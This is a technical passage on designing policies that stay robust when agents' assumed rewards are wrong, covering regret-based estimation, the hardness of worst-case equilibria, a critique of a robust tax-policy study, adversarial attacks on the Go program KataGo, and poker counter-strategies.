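An analyst who allows for mistakes has to estimate two things from the same data: what the agent wants, and how well it pursues it. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, do this for advertisers who bid for space next to search results. Each advertiser places an unknown value v on a click. For any alternative bid, the auction records show how many more clicks it would have brought, Δx, and how much more it would have cost, Δp. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if

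v·Δx − Δp ≤ ε for every alternative bid.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought 10 more clicks for 300 more coins, and a lower one would have lost 10 clicks and saved 150 coins. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between 15 and 30 coins. If its regret may be as high as 50 coins, the range widens to between 10 and 35. The data therefore give a set of pairs (v, ε) of click value and regret, and the designer has to decide how much regret is plausible to get a range for v. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses the same inequalities and picks the pair with the smallest regret.

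In auction data from Microsoft, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 percent below their estimated value. Each advertiser had almost no regret on some listings, but regret well above zero on most.

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check estimates of players' values because they had assigned the values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people in groups of five bid in simulated ad auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Each player earned an assigned value of between 21 and 45 coins per click. In the second half, after the players had gained experience, their regret was between 10 and 20 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Value estimates that assumed low regret were at least as accurate as those that assumed an equilibrium.

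Players' losses varied widely around the average. Those with the highest value per click lost less than 6 percent, while those with the lowest lost more than half because they kept bidding too much. Values were assigned at random, so the low-value players were not simply worse at bidding. The gap was smaller in coins than in percentage terms, because low-value players mostly win the positions that few people click on. Every method also estimated the low-value players' values poorly.

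The experimenters knew the true values, so all of this regret came from the players' mistakes, not from wrong assumptions about what they wanted. The regret therefore measures δ, not γ. A designer who relies on such data should give each kind of agent its own δ. Setting the reward error, γ, still requires separate evidence, such as choices between known amounts of money and effort.

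## Whether the worst case can be found

Suppose a designer fixes the row player at T in Samuelson's game, sets the slack to 0.2 and searches for the column player's most harmful response. That response is to play R one time in five, which leaves the row player with 90. If the search stops too early, at one time in a hundred, it leaves the row player with 99.5, and the designer concludes that T is safer than B. As long as the search stays within the slack, its errors can only make a policy look safer than it is, because the column player could actually play any response the search finds.

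### What makes the search hard

A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and nobody knows a fast method for these problems either.

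If that description is a full payoff table, finding the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is easy. The principal's payoff and the limits on regret are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program gives the exact answer. The program has 343 unknowns and 21 limits on regret for three followers with seven actions each, but 282 million unknowns for ten such followers. Researchers therefore usually describe large games in a compact form, such as a road map with a rule for delays, and call these games *succinct*.

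Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed that in many kinds of succinct game, it is NP-hard to find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward. Barman and Ligett proved in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) that it is NP-hard even to find a coarse correlated equilibrium whose total reward is above the lowest possible for such an equilibrium. If a principal loses whatever the followers earn in total, it is therefore NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium that is worse for the principal than the least harmful one.

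Their proof turns a hard problem into a game. In the original problem, n players each choose an action, and it is hard to tell whether any combination of actions produces a total of K or more. In the game, each player can also stay out. If nobody stays out, the players share the total equally. If exactly one player stays out, that player gets K/n. If several stay out, each of them gets e/n, where e is at least K/n but less than K. In both of these cases, the players who stay in get nothing.

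If everyone stays out, no player gains by joining alone, so this is an equilibrium, with a total payoff of e. To earn more than e, the players must sometimes all take part. But any one of them could then get K/n by staying out, so they will all take part only if the total on those occasions averages at least K. Finding an equilibrium with a total above e therefore means solving the puzzle.

Barman and Ligett extend the result to near-equilibria with small enough slack, and to potential games, which are usually among the easiest to solve. The result also applies when the designer can get the payoffs only by querying a simulator.

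Real followers may find a harmful equilibrium even when a computer cannot. NP-hardness describes the hardest games of a kind, and a particular tax system or road network may be much easier. Followers may also have years to experiment, and they need to find only one harmful equilibrium, while the designer has to rule out all of them. In some games the difficulty may still prevent harm, since players in the puzzle game may well just stay out.

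The worst case is easier to find in *aggregative* games, where each player's reward depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, as when sellers face a price set by their total output. Barman and Ligett give a polynomial-time algorithm for such games that finds a near-equilibrium with almost the highest total reward. A principal who loses what the sellers gain could use it to find nearly the worst case.

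### Hardness when every player hedges

Robust equilibria, in which every player guards against errors in its own rewards, can be hard to compute even in two-player zero-sum matrix games. A linear program solves the ordinary version of these games, but the robust version is PPAD-hard, because payoff intervals can turn a zero-sum game into any two-player game. McMahan and colleagues explain that hedging puts a penalty on each player's payoff, and this penalty can depend on the product of the two players' strategies.

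The problem becomes easy if the penalty splits into two parts, one for each player's strategy. A player cannot change the part that depends on its opponent, so that part does not affect its choice. The problem then reduces to a zero-sum game with a separate penalty for each player, which McMahan and colleagues show how to solve in polynomial time. They call uncertainty sets whose penalty splits this way *efficiently player-decomposable*.

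A small change to the set can make this difference. Limiting the sum of a player's squared errors over all cells to ρ² gives the penalty ρ‖xᵢ‖‖x₋ᵢ‖, which is a product. If the same limit applies separately to each action of the opponent, the penalty is only ρ‖xᵢ‖. (The formula that McMahan and colleagues print for this second set uses the wrong norm and still gives a product.)

### The guarantee for smooth games

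Zhao and colleagues get around the hardness of finding harmful equilibria by restricting the kind of game. Their Theorem 1 covers *smooth* games, in which selfish play cannot waste too much of the total reward. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, give the definition in terms of rewards. Let W(x) be the agents' total reward under joint play x, and let x\* be the play with the highest total. The game is smooth with constants κ and μ if, for every x,

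Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ\*, x₋ᵢ) ≥ κW(x\*) − μW(x).

The left side adds up what each agent would get by switching alone to its part of x\*. In an equilibrium no such switch pays, so this sum is at most W(x). Rearranging gives

W(x) ≥ κW(x\*)/(1 + μ).

Every equilibrium, including every coarse correlated one, therefore achieves at least this fraction of the highest total. The largest fraction that can be proved this way is the *robust price of anarchy*. Zhao and colleagues work with costs, so their version, ρ, is at least 1.

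Their theorem replaces total reward with harm to the principal. It gives an algorithm that finds a near-equilibrium with at least 1/ρ of the greatest harm any equilibrium can do, minus a small error. The running time is polynomial in the number of agents, the number of actions, ρ and the inverse of the error. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess a level of harm, y.
2. For the average play so far, list what each agent would gain from each possible switch, and how far the harm falls short of y. The aim is to bring every number on this list down to almost zero.
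3. Give each number that is still too high a weight in proportion to its excess, and find some joint play that makes the weighted sum zero or less.
4. Include this play in the average and repeat from step 2. After T rounds, the remaining excess is roughly proportional to 1/√T.
5. If step 3 fails, try a lower y. Otherwise, try a higher one.

A routine that carries out step 3 is called a *halfspace oracle*, because the plays it may return all lie on one side of a flat boundary. This step is the hard part of the problem, since the best joint play may be one combination among millions. Zhao and colleagues give each agent a loss made up of its own weighted regret and a share of the weighted harm, then have all the agents run a no-regret learning algorithm. Smoothness limits how much worse the result can be than the best combination, which gives the factor 1/ρ.

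### What the 0.4 bound means

In a linear congestion game, drivers choose routes and the delay on each road rises linearly with its traffic. For these games, ρ is 2.5, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the algorithm finds at least 40% of the greatest possible harm, up to the small error.

A search that misses some of the worst-case harm can mislead a designer who compares policies. Suppose the principal's reward is 100 when unharmed, and the worst equilibrium lowers it by 50 under policy P and by 25 under policy Q. The search is guaranteed to find a loss of only 20 under P, so P's estimated value may be 80. If the search finds the full loss under Q, Q's estimated value is 75. The designer then chooses P, although its true worst-case value is 50.

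A cautious designer can use the bound to put an upper limit on the greatest harm, given the harm the search finds. If the search finds a harm of 20, the greatest harm is at most about 50, so the policy is sure to earn about 50 or more. But if it finds a harm of 40, the greatest harm could be 100, and there is no useful guarantee. The bound is also uninformative when the equilibria differ little in harm. If their harm ranges from 20 to 50, even the least harmful one reaches 0.4 of the maximum, so any equilibrium would satisfy the bound.

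Zhao and colleagues state the 0.4 bound for any linear measure of harm, meaning any payoff function averaged over outcomes. Their theorem does not support this. Its ρ depends on the smoothness of both the agents' own game and a game in which each agent's reward is the harm to the principal. The second game may not be smooth if the harm requires coordination.

For example, suppose 20 drivers each choose between a bridge and a tunnel, both of which take ten minutes whatever the traffic. The principal is harmed only if all 20 choose the bridge. That outcome is an equilibrium because no driver would save time by switching. But if all the drivers are using the tunnel, one who switches alone does no harm, so drivers rewarded for harm have no reason to switch. Even if the other 19 choose at random, a driver who takes the bridge does harm only about once in 524,000 attempts.

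It may also be hard to work out how smooth a new game is. Anagnostides and Sandholm show that a linear program can find the robust price of anarchy when the payoff table is written out in full, but that computing it is NP-hard for succinct games. The designer of a new simulator will usually not know its ρ.

But learning can do much better than the bound. Anagnostides and Sandholm describe a three-by-three game where smoothness gives no guarantee, yet a standard learning algorithm comes close to the highest total reward. A search for harm that uses similar learning may also find much more than 0.4 of the maximum, but the designer cannot rely on this.

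### What is lost with deep learning

Zhao and colleagues did not run this algorithm in their experiments. They write that it has "no known implementations" for such games, because no-regret learning requires too much computation. Their practical method, Algorithm 1, uses ordinary deep reinforcement learning for the self-play, and the 0.4 bound does not cover it.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm can calculate each agent's gain from every alternative action. The practical method estimates these gains using briefly trained copies of the agents, which can make the estimated regret too low. In the tax simulation, the copies appear to get five batches of experience for each estimate, compared with 450,000 episodes in the original training. A taxpayer's best alternative may be a new trade or place to work that takes far longer to learn. The simulated agents may then stray too far from their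 own interests, which makes the principal too cautious. If the agents themselves learn too slowly to discover harmful behaviour, the principal is not cautious enough. Both errors can occur in the same run, so the final value may be too high or too low.

The slack also no longer corresponds to any reward error γ in the larger experiments, where it is set to −10 and −30. Zhao and colleagues chose −30 for the tax simulation by testing five values between 0 and −40 on taxpayers with a risk aversion of 0.27. The final results also include this group.

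A negative slack may even stop the agents from acting as adversaries. In the tax simulation, each agent's multiplier starts at 20 and changes by 0.01 times the difference between estimated regret and slack. With the sign of the update corrected, a slack of −30 raises the multiplier by 0.3 at every update if the estimated regret averages zero. As the multiplier rises, the agents put less weight on harming the principal, until they behave almost like ordinary taxpayers.

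The multipliers need to be updated. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their grid experiment with fixed multipliers, no value led the agents to the near-equilibria that were best for them and worst for the principal. In Samuelson's game, for example, the column player chooses R one time in five only because its multiplier keeps moving back and forth across 50.

This also weakens the tests against hostile agents, which behave like adversaries with fixed multipliers of 4 (for Q = 0.25) and 1 (for Q = 1). A principal that does well against both may still fail against a near-equilibrium that no adversary with a fixed multiplier reaches.

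Finally, for each method in the matrix experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained 20 policies from different random seeds and reported only the best 10. If scores follow a bell curve, the best 10 average about 0.77 standard deviations above the mean of all 20. This selection raises scores more for methods whose results vary more, and Zhao and colleagues say their own method may fail to converge from a bad start.

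In the tax simulation, the researchers kept three of nine runs for each method, and for their own method they had first picked those nine from 15 candidates. Discarding bad runs is reasonable if a designer can do the same before deployment, using a validation test that predicts real performance. The main text describes this kind of selection for the matrix experiments, but according to the appendix, the researchers dropped the worst *evaluation* runs, which a designer could not do in advance. The discarded runs may be the most informative for judging a method that is supposed to prevent rare disasters.

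### Policies that beat one adversary and lose to the next

The most detailed evidence on weak searches comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but researchers trained an adversary that beat it 97 percent of the time. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures it, a trap that amateurs can easily learn to avoid. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses against such attacks.

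KataGo's developer had already added positions from this attack to the program's training, and the resulting version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program, using 8 percent as much computing power as the defence had used. The adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent with a slight variation on the original attack.

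The second defence consisted of nine rounds of training a new adversary against the program and then the program against that adversary. By the end, the program lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained with. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's computing power, won 81 percent of games when the program used a moderate amount of search. The third defence, a different type of neural network, did not remove the weakness either.

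During the nine rounds, three versions of the program seemed unusually hard to beat. The final adversary beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions were no more robust than the last one and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck during training. A designer who had stopped at one of those versions would have seen good test results even though the program was still vulnerable.

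An adversary in Go can play any strategy that wins, whereas an adversary in the wrong-rewards problem has to stay near an equilibrium. This constraint rules out some attacks, so a principal may be safer than KataGo. But it also makes the worst case harder to find, because the adversary has to keep every agent's regret within the slack while it looks for behavior that harms the principal. The Go adversaries had a simple goal and could query KataGo's network freely, and some of them still got stuck.

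More recent studies find the same problem elsewhere. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against one kind of learned attacker, trained with 432 different settings. The most damaging 5 percent of settings overlapped little from one defence to another. Testing a policy with an attacker tuned on a different policy may therefore greatly understate the danger. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its attackers separately for each policy, and points out that earlier evaluations used far fewer attackers, in some cases only 30 or 50. Both papers study a single agent under attack, so they are more useful for deciding how to run a search than for understanding how followers behave.

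The number of other agents also matters. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks through third parties in games with many players. Retraining the victim against the attackers did not protect it well. An existing defence based on a Stackelberg model worked with one victim and one attacker, but failed when the number of attackers changed and the attackers retrained.

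### Bounding the harm that a search may have missed

A search gives an upper limit on the policy's worst-case value. To find out how much harm it may have missed, the designer also needs a lower limit, and the multipliers can provide one. Choose any λ ≥ 0 and minimise

principal's payoff + λ × (follower's regret − ε)

over *all* the follower's responses. For every response within the slack, the added term is zero or negative. The minimum therefore cannot be higher than the true worst-case value.

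In Samuelson's game, with the row player at T and a slack of 0.2, λ = 40 gives a lower limit of 82 and λ = 50 gives 90. If a search has found a response that leaves the row player with 95, the true worst-case value is between 90 and 95.

Dynamic programming can calculate this limit exactly in a small Markov game with one follower, because the follower's best possible reward against a fixed policy is a constant. With several followers, the calculation can become hard again because each one's best alternative depends on what the others do. The designer can instead ignore the followers' rewards and treat them as one hostile opponent. This makes the game zero-sum, and *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) describes how to compute the values of such games when they have finitely many states and actions. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025)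 notes that a zero-sum game with a fixed number of steps has a policy that guarantees its value against any opponent. But a limit that ignores the followers' rewards may be too low to be useful, and for T in Samuelson's game it is 50 at every slack.

Proven bounds can also replace the rough estimates of regret. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) proves an upper bound on what each agent could earn with its best response and a lower bound on what it currently earns. The difference is an upper bound on the agent's regret. If this bound is below the slack, the simulated followers' regret is within the allowed limit, although a more harmful response may still exist.

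### Tests that would expose a weak search

The simplest test is to run the search on a game with a known answer. In Samuelson's game with a slack of 0.2, it should find that T is worth 90. In the matching game with a slack of 0.1, where the leader plays U a quarter of the time, it should find 2.85. For one-shot games with a few players, a linear program gives the exact worst case, so a designer can check the search on hundreds of random games. The game with 20 drivers is a harder test, because agents who learn by trial and error find the harmful equilibrium very hard to detect, even though it is obvious to a person.

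In large simulations the true worst case is unknown, but the designer can still check whether the search results are consistent. A larger slack allows more responses, so it can't raise the worst-case value of a fixed policy. If the value found by the search rises as the slack grows, the search missed a more harmful response. The designer can also play each policy against the adversaries trained for other policies. If one of them stays within the slack and does more harm than the policy's own adversary, the search for that policy was too weak. The same comparison revealed weaknesses in the three versions of KataGo that had seemed robust.

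After training, the designer should freeze the policy and train new adversaries against it, with different starting points and settings. It helps to plot the harm the adversaries do against the computing power used to train them. If the harm is still rising when the budget runs out, the search is unfinished. A flat curve is only weak evidence of safety, since all the adversaries may be stuck at the same local optimum. The average over adversaries can hide a single disastrous one, so the designer should report the worst results separately.

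Different kinds of search are less likely to miss the same weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two methods. ISMCTS-BR combines learning with a compute-heavy tree search to find a best response to a given policy, while MADRID looks for varied situations where the policy does badly, without training an adversary. A designer can also change the adversary's goal, for example from lowering the policy's reward to raising its regret.

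## What robustness costs when the assumed rewards are right

If the real agents' rewards match those assumed in the simulation, a robust policy, trained for the worst case, usually earns less than the ordinary policy, which is the best one for those rewards. This difference is the robust policy's *nominal loss*. The *protection gained* is how much more the robust policy earns than the ordinary policy in the worst case. In Samuelson's game, with a reward error above 0.5, a row player who switches from T to B has a nominal loss of 1 and gains 49 points of protection.

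If the uncertainty set includes the response that the assumed rewards predict, a robust policy earns at least its worst-case value when those rewards are right. The nominal loss is therefore at most the difference between the best nominal payoff and that worst-case value. The worst-case value can only stay the same or fall as the set grows, so this bound can only stay the same or rise. In the matching game with a slack of 0.1, the leader's worst-case value is 2.87 and the nominal optimum is 3.5, so the bound is 0.63. The leader earns 3.18 against a follower with the assumed rewards, so the actual nominal loss is only 0.32.

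The nominal loss usually grows with the set, because the principal moves further from the best policy for the assumed rewards. It does not have to. Suppose a principal has three policies with these payoffs:

| Policy | Assumed rewards | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 70 | 70 |

A designer who guards only against small errors in the assumed rewards chooses policy 2, which has a nominal loss of 20. If the designer also guards against large errors, the choice changes to policy 3 and the nominal loss drops to 10.

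The nominal loss can't be negative, because it is measured against the best policy for the assumed rewards. But in a large simulation nobody knows that policy, so researchers compare the robust policy with whatever ordinary training found, and the robust one sometimes scores higher. Ordinary training may have settled on a mediocre policy, while training against more varied opponents would have taught the principal more. The test agents may also settle on a different equilibrium from the one in training, even with the same rewards, and only the robust principal has been trained to handle that.

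### The four-player matrix game

Zhao and colleagues tested their method in a four-player game with random payoffs, played for 500 steps. They trained one principal in the ordinary way, on agents with the assumed rewards. They trained four more on agents with other rewards, and two with their adversarial search, using slacks of −10 and 50. Each principal then met agents with the assumed rewards, two hostile types and two risk-averse types, all of which had learned their behaviour by reinforcement learning. A higher Q means more hostility, and a higher k more risk aversion. These are the principals' average rewards, with standard errors:

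| Training | Assumed agents | Hostile, Q = 0.25 | Hostile, Q = 1 | Risk-averse, k = 0.05 | Risk-averse, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 104 ± 51 | −6 ± 34 | −232 ± 29 | 383 ± 14 | 352 ± 43 |
| On hostile agents, Q = 0.25 | 143 ± 35 | 65 ± 35 | −191 ± 36 | 236 ± 24 | 292 ± 28 |
| On hostile agents, Q = 1 | 131 ± 63 | −23 ± 10 | −47 ± 8 | 286 ± 35 | 290 ± 36 |
| On risk-averse agents, k = 0.05 | −20 ± 44 | −112 ± 16 | −222 ± 29 | 404 ± 47 | 464 ± 1 |
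| On risk-averse agents, k = 0.2 | −53 ± 32 | −150 ± 20 | −283 ± 30 | 465 ± 1 | 358 ± 71 |
| Robust, slack −10 | 227 ± 51 | 49 ± 12 | −137 ± 43 | 265 ± 42 | 292 ± 38 |
| Robust, slack 50 | 221 ± 81 | 48 ± 30 | −53 ± 14 | 460 ± 34 | 481 ± 39 |

With the assumed agents, the principal trained with a slack of 50 earned 221, compared with 104 from ordinary training. Robust training therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the principal's reward here, but the difference of 117 has a standard error of about 95, so it could easily be chance. The researchers had also already dropped the worst half of the runs for each method. The benefit is much clearer with the most hostile agents, where the robust principal earned −53 and the ordinary one −232, a difference of 179 with a standard error of about 32.

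Ordinary training probably fell well short of the best policy for the assumed agents, since both principals trained on hostile agents also scored higher with the assumed agents than the ordinarily trained principal did. Zhao and colleagues write that principals generally do best with the type of agent they trained on. Among the five principals trained without the adversarial search, this is true only of the two trained on hostile agents. The two trained on risk-averse agents each did better with the other's type than with their own. When learning is this unreliable, we can learn little about the true nominal loss by comparing scores.

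The paper also states that the principal with a slack of 50 was within a standard error of the best score for every type of agent, and the table supports this. The principal with a slack of −10 did worse with both risk-averse types than the principal trained in the ordinary way. It gained some protection against hostility but none against risk aversion, which is another way the assumed rewards can be wrong.

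### Taxing a simulated economy

The second experiment uses the simulated economy with four taxpayers. The designer assumes that their risk aversion is k = 0.23 and that the entropy bonus, which makes their behaviour somewhat random, has a weight of 0.025.

The principal tries to maximise a measure of social welfare,

(1 − G × N/(N − 1)) × total income,

where N is the number of taxpayers and G is the *Gini coefficient*, a standard measure of inequality. The first factor is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one person has all of it. Suppose the four incomes are 10, 10, 20 and 40. The total is 80 and G is 0.3125, so welfare is about 47. If everyone had 15 instead, the total would be only 60, but welfare would rise to 60.

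Zhao and colleagues compared their robust tax with three simple policies: no tax, the US federal income tax rates of 2018, and the *Saez formula*, which estimates the best rates from economic theory and adjusts them as the economy changes. They also followed an earlier system, the AI Economist, to train taxes in the ordinary way on the assumed taxpayers and on five other groups. The table shows the welfare each tax achieved with each group.

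| Tax policy | Assumed taxpayers | k = 0.11 | k = 0.19 | k = 0.27 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Robust training, slack −30 | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |
| Ordinary training, assumed taxpayers | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
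| Ordinary training, k = 0.11 | 253 | 683 | 506 | 140 | 255 | 129 |
| Ordinary training, k = 0.19 | 308 | 665 | 543 | 82 | 256 | 131 |
| Ordinary training, k = 0.27 | 339 | 603 | 477 | 137 | 266 | 129 |
| Ordinary training, noise 0.25 | 324 | 625 | 501 | 121 | 263 | 128 |
| Ordinary training, noise 2.5 | 104 | 636 | 246 | 49 | 251 | 135 |

With the assumed taxpayers, the robust tax achieved 375 and the ordinary one 386, a loss of 11, or about 3 percent. The standard error of this difference is about 9, so the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 7.5 percent.

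A wrong assumption can do far more damage. The tax trained on people with k = 0.11 achieved only 253 with the assumed taxpayers, a third less than the tax trained on those taxpayers and much less than no tax. Losses could also be large when the error was smaller. The tax trained on k = 0.19 achieved 82 with people whose k was 0.27, about half of what they achieved with no tax. Training on very noisy taxpayers had the worst trade-off, adding 6 points with that group and losing 282 with the assumed one.

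The robust tax's protection is harder to judge. With people at k = 0.27, it achieved 164, compared with 123 for the ordinary tax. But the researchers had used this same group to choose the slack and to select among training runs. Ordinary training on people with k = 0.27 also achieved only 137 when tested on them, less than no tax did. Giving ordinary training the correct reward would therefore have closed only about a third of the gap between the two taxes. Much of the robust tax's advantage at k = 0.27 may come from better learning or from the selection rather than from protection against a wrong reward.

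The Saez formula did even better at k = 0.27, scoring 189, and lost only 5 points with the assumed taxpayers. Compared with the ordinary tax, the robust tax loses 11 points if k is 0.23 and gains 41 if k is 0.27. If the designer is sure that k is one of these two values, the robust tax is better on average when the probability of 0.27 is above 21 percent. For the Saez formula, the threshold is 7 percent. However, the formula did worse than the robust tax when people were less risk-averse than assumed, scoring 597 at k = 0.11 while the robust tax scored 646.

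Two of the paper's claims do not match these numbers. The first is that the robust tax performs "within standard error of top-1 on all agent types". With the assumed taxpayers, its score is below the best by about the sum of the two standard errors. With every other group the gap is larger than that sum, and at k = 0.11 it is 37 points, with standard errors of 6 and 7.

The other claim is that the method improves welfare by 15 percent, even with taxpayers it has not seen before. The 15 percent figure comes from the assumed taxpayers, for whom welfare was 375 with the robust tax and 326 with no tax. For the same taxpayers, ordinary training improved welfare by 18 percent compared with no tax. For the five other groups, the robust tax improved welfare over no tax by 1 to 23 percent.

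A better argument for the robust tax is that its largest shortfall from the best score in any column is 37 points, compared with 66 for the ordinary tax and 86 for the Saez formula. In percentage terms, though, the largest shortfall is 13 percent for both the robust tax and the formula, and 35 percent for the ordinary tax.

Robust training also takes more computing power, whether or not the assumed rewards are right. In both experiments, the adversarial method ran on 95 processors and ordinary training on 15. In the tax simulation, searching for a good slack took additional computing power.

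Agrawal and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary training when small changes to their macroeconomic simulator made policies optimised in it noticeably less effective. The changes were not limited to agents' rewards, so the protection their adversarial training provided is evidence about simulator errors in general. It does not establish how much performance a designer gives up when the simulator is right.

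### How the cost grows with the error

In small games the nominal loss can be calculated exactly, and it grows in different ways. In Samuelson's game, a row player who guards only against reward errors loses nothing until γ reaches 0.5, and loses 1 point from then on, however large the error. In the matching game the loss depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty:

| Reward error γ | Nominal loss, guarding only against reward errors | Nominal loss, limiting average regret to 2γ |
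|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

In the middle column, the loss equals γ. In the last column, it is √(2γ), so quadrupling the error only doubles the loss, but even a tiny error causes a relatively large loss.

Square roots also appear in a long-studied problem in economics, in which a seller (the principal) offers a menu of products and prices without knowing what each buyer wants. Each buyer chooses whatever gives it the most value after subtracting the price. Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, show that a slight error about buyers' preferences can cause a large loss that does not vanish as the error shrinks. The cause is again a tie, because a seller who maximises profit raises each price until some buyer is just about to choose another product or buy nothing.

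For example, suppose a basic and a premium product cost nothing to make. Half of the buyers value the premium one at 1 and the basic one at 0.5, and the other half value either at 0.3. The seller's best menu charges 0.8 for premium and 0.3 for basic. The first group buys premium and the second buys basic, for a profit of 0.55 per buyer. But the first group gains 0.2 from either product, and the second gains nothing by buying.

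Suppose the first group values premium 0.01 less than the seller assumed and basic 0.01 more, while the second group values both 0.01 less. The first group then switches to basic, the second buys nothing, and the average profit falls to 0.15.

Madarász and Prat's remedy is for the seller to calculate the best menu as if the model were right, then give buyers a fixed share of the profit on each product as a discount. An earlier version of the work, Madaràsz and Prat (2010), in *Screening with an Approximate Type Space*, gives a formula for the share. Suppose the most profit that any sale could produce is 1, and each real buyer values every product within γ of what some buyer in the model does. The share is then

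s = √(2γ).

A larger share costs the seller more profit, up to s per sale. But it also makes the more profitable products more attractive, because their discounts are larger. If one product is more profitable than another by d, its discount is larger by s × d. An error of γ in each valuation can change a buyer's preference between two products by at most 2γ, so a buyer will switch to a less profitable product only if s × d is at most 2γ. The switch then costs the seller at most 2γ/s. The two losses add up to

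s + 2γ/s,

which is smallest when s = √(2γ), where it equals 2√(2γ).

This compares the profit with what the seller expected from its model. The best menu for the real buyers might have earned more than that, so the proof repeats the argument and bounds the total loss by 4√(2γ). If the model was right, the seller loses at most the share itself, because this kind of discount can only move the modelled buyers towards products that are at least as profitable.

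In the example, an error of 0.01 gives a share of 14 percent. The prices fall to about 0.69 and 0.26, and every buyer chooses what the seller intended as long as the errors are no larger than 0.01. The seller earns 0.47, compared with 0.55 at the original prices if the model was right and 0.15 in the case above. A share just over 4 percent would have been enough here, but the formula gives a larger one because it has to work for every set of products and buyers.

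The general bound is much weaker than this. For γ = 0.01 it allows a loss of 0.57, which is more than the seller's entire expected profit. It guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the error is about 0.0003 or less. The theorem is useful mainly because it guarantees that the loss goes to zero as the model improves. Madarász and Prat prove that a seller who starts from the model's best menu and changes only the prices cannot get this guarantee without sharing profit in some similar way.

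Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, study a seller who can benefit from buyers' tolerance for small losses of up to ε. With finitely many constraints on the seller, the extra revenue would grow at most in proportion to ε when ε is small, as the value of a linear program does. With infinitely many, a known argument shows only that the extra revenue is at most a multiple of √ε. Halving the error in the assumed rewards therefore may not halve the reward a designer gives up to guard against it.

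### Trade-off curves in poker

Poker researchers measured the trade-off between nominal payoff and protection long before the tax experiments. A poker program with a model of its opponent can play the best response to that model, which wins the most if the model is right but may lose heavily if it is wrong. It can instead play a Nash equilibrium strategy, which is safe against everyone but wins little from weak opponents. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, calculated strategies between these two for two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

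Johanson and colleagues assume that the opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise plays whatever hurts the program most. The program's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at w = 0 and a best response to the model at w = 1. A strategy's *exploitability* is how far its payoff falls below the equilibrium value against the worst possible opponent. They prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response, so varying w gives the best available trade-offs between exploitability and payoff against the model.

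They plotted these curves for two opponents and described both as highly concave. Starting from the best response, the program could at first become far less exploitable while giving up only a little of what it won from the modelled opponent. After that, each further gain in safety reduced those winnings by a larger amount.

In a second test they trained a response to each of seven programs, with w chosen to keep exploitability near 100. The unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. Four of the seven show how much the price of safety varied:

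| Modelled opponent | Best response, against it | Restricted response, against it | Best response, average against seven others | Restricted response, average against seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | −30 | 50 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | −167 | 37 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | −318 | 11 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | −472 | 7 |

At about the same exploitability, the nominal loss was 5 percent against S1399 and 73 percent against A60. S1399 is close to an equilibrium player, so a program can win nearly as much as possible from it without taking risks. A60 is a failed experiment with enormous weaknesses, and a program has to play very strangely to profit from all of them. The same level of protection may therefore cause a small nominal loss in one game or against one opponent and a very large one in another.

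The results for two similar opponents, S1239 and S1399, come closest to showing what happens when an assumption is slightly wrong. The same algorithm produced both, and they differ only in how long it ran. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75, while the restricted response to S1399 won 105, almost as much as the 106 won by the best response to S1239. Using the restricted response therefore gained 30 when the model was slightly wrong, after giving up 6 when the model was right.

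Poker is a zero-sum game, where ties cause no sudden losses, and these models describe an opponent's behaviour, not its reward. The trade-off curves for games like Samuelson's may therefore have a different shape. In Samuelson's game the trade-off is a straight line. Each extra percentage point of probability on T raises the row player's nominal payoff by 0.01 and lowers its guaranteed payoff by 0.49, so no intermediate mix is an especially good compromise. Gonzales and colleagues argue that noise and risk aversion expose a frontier in Markov games along which a designer trades expected performance for robustness.

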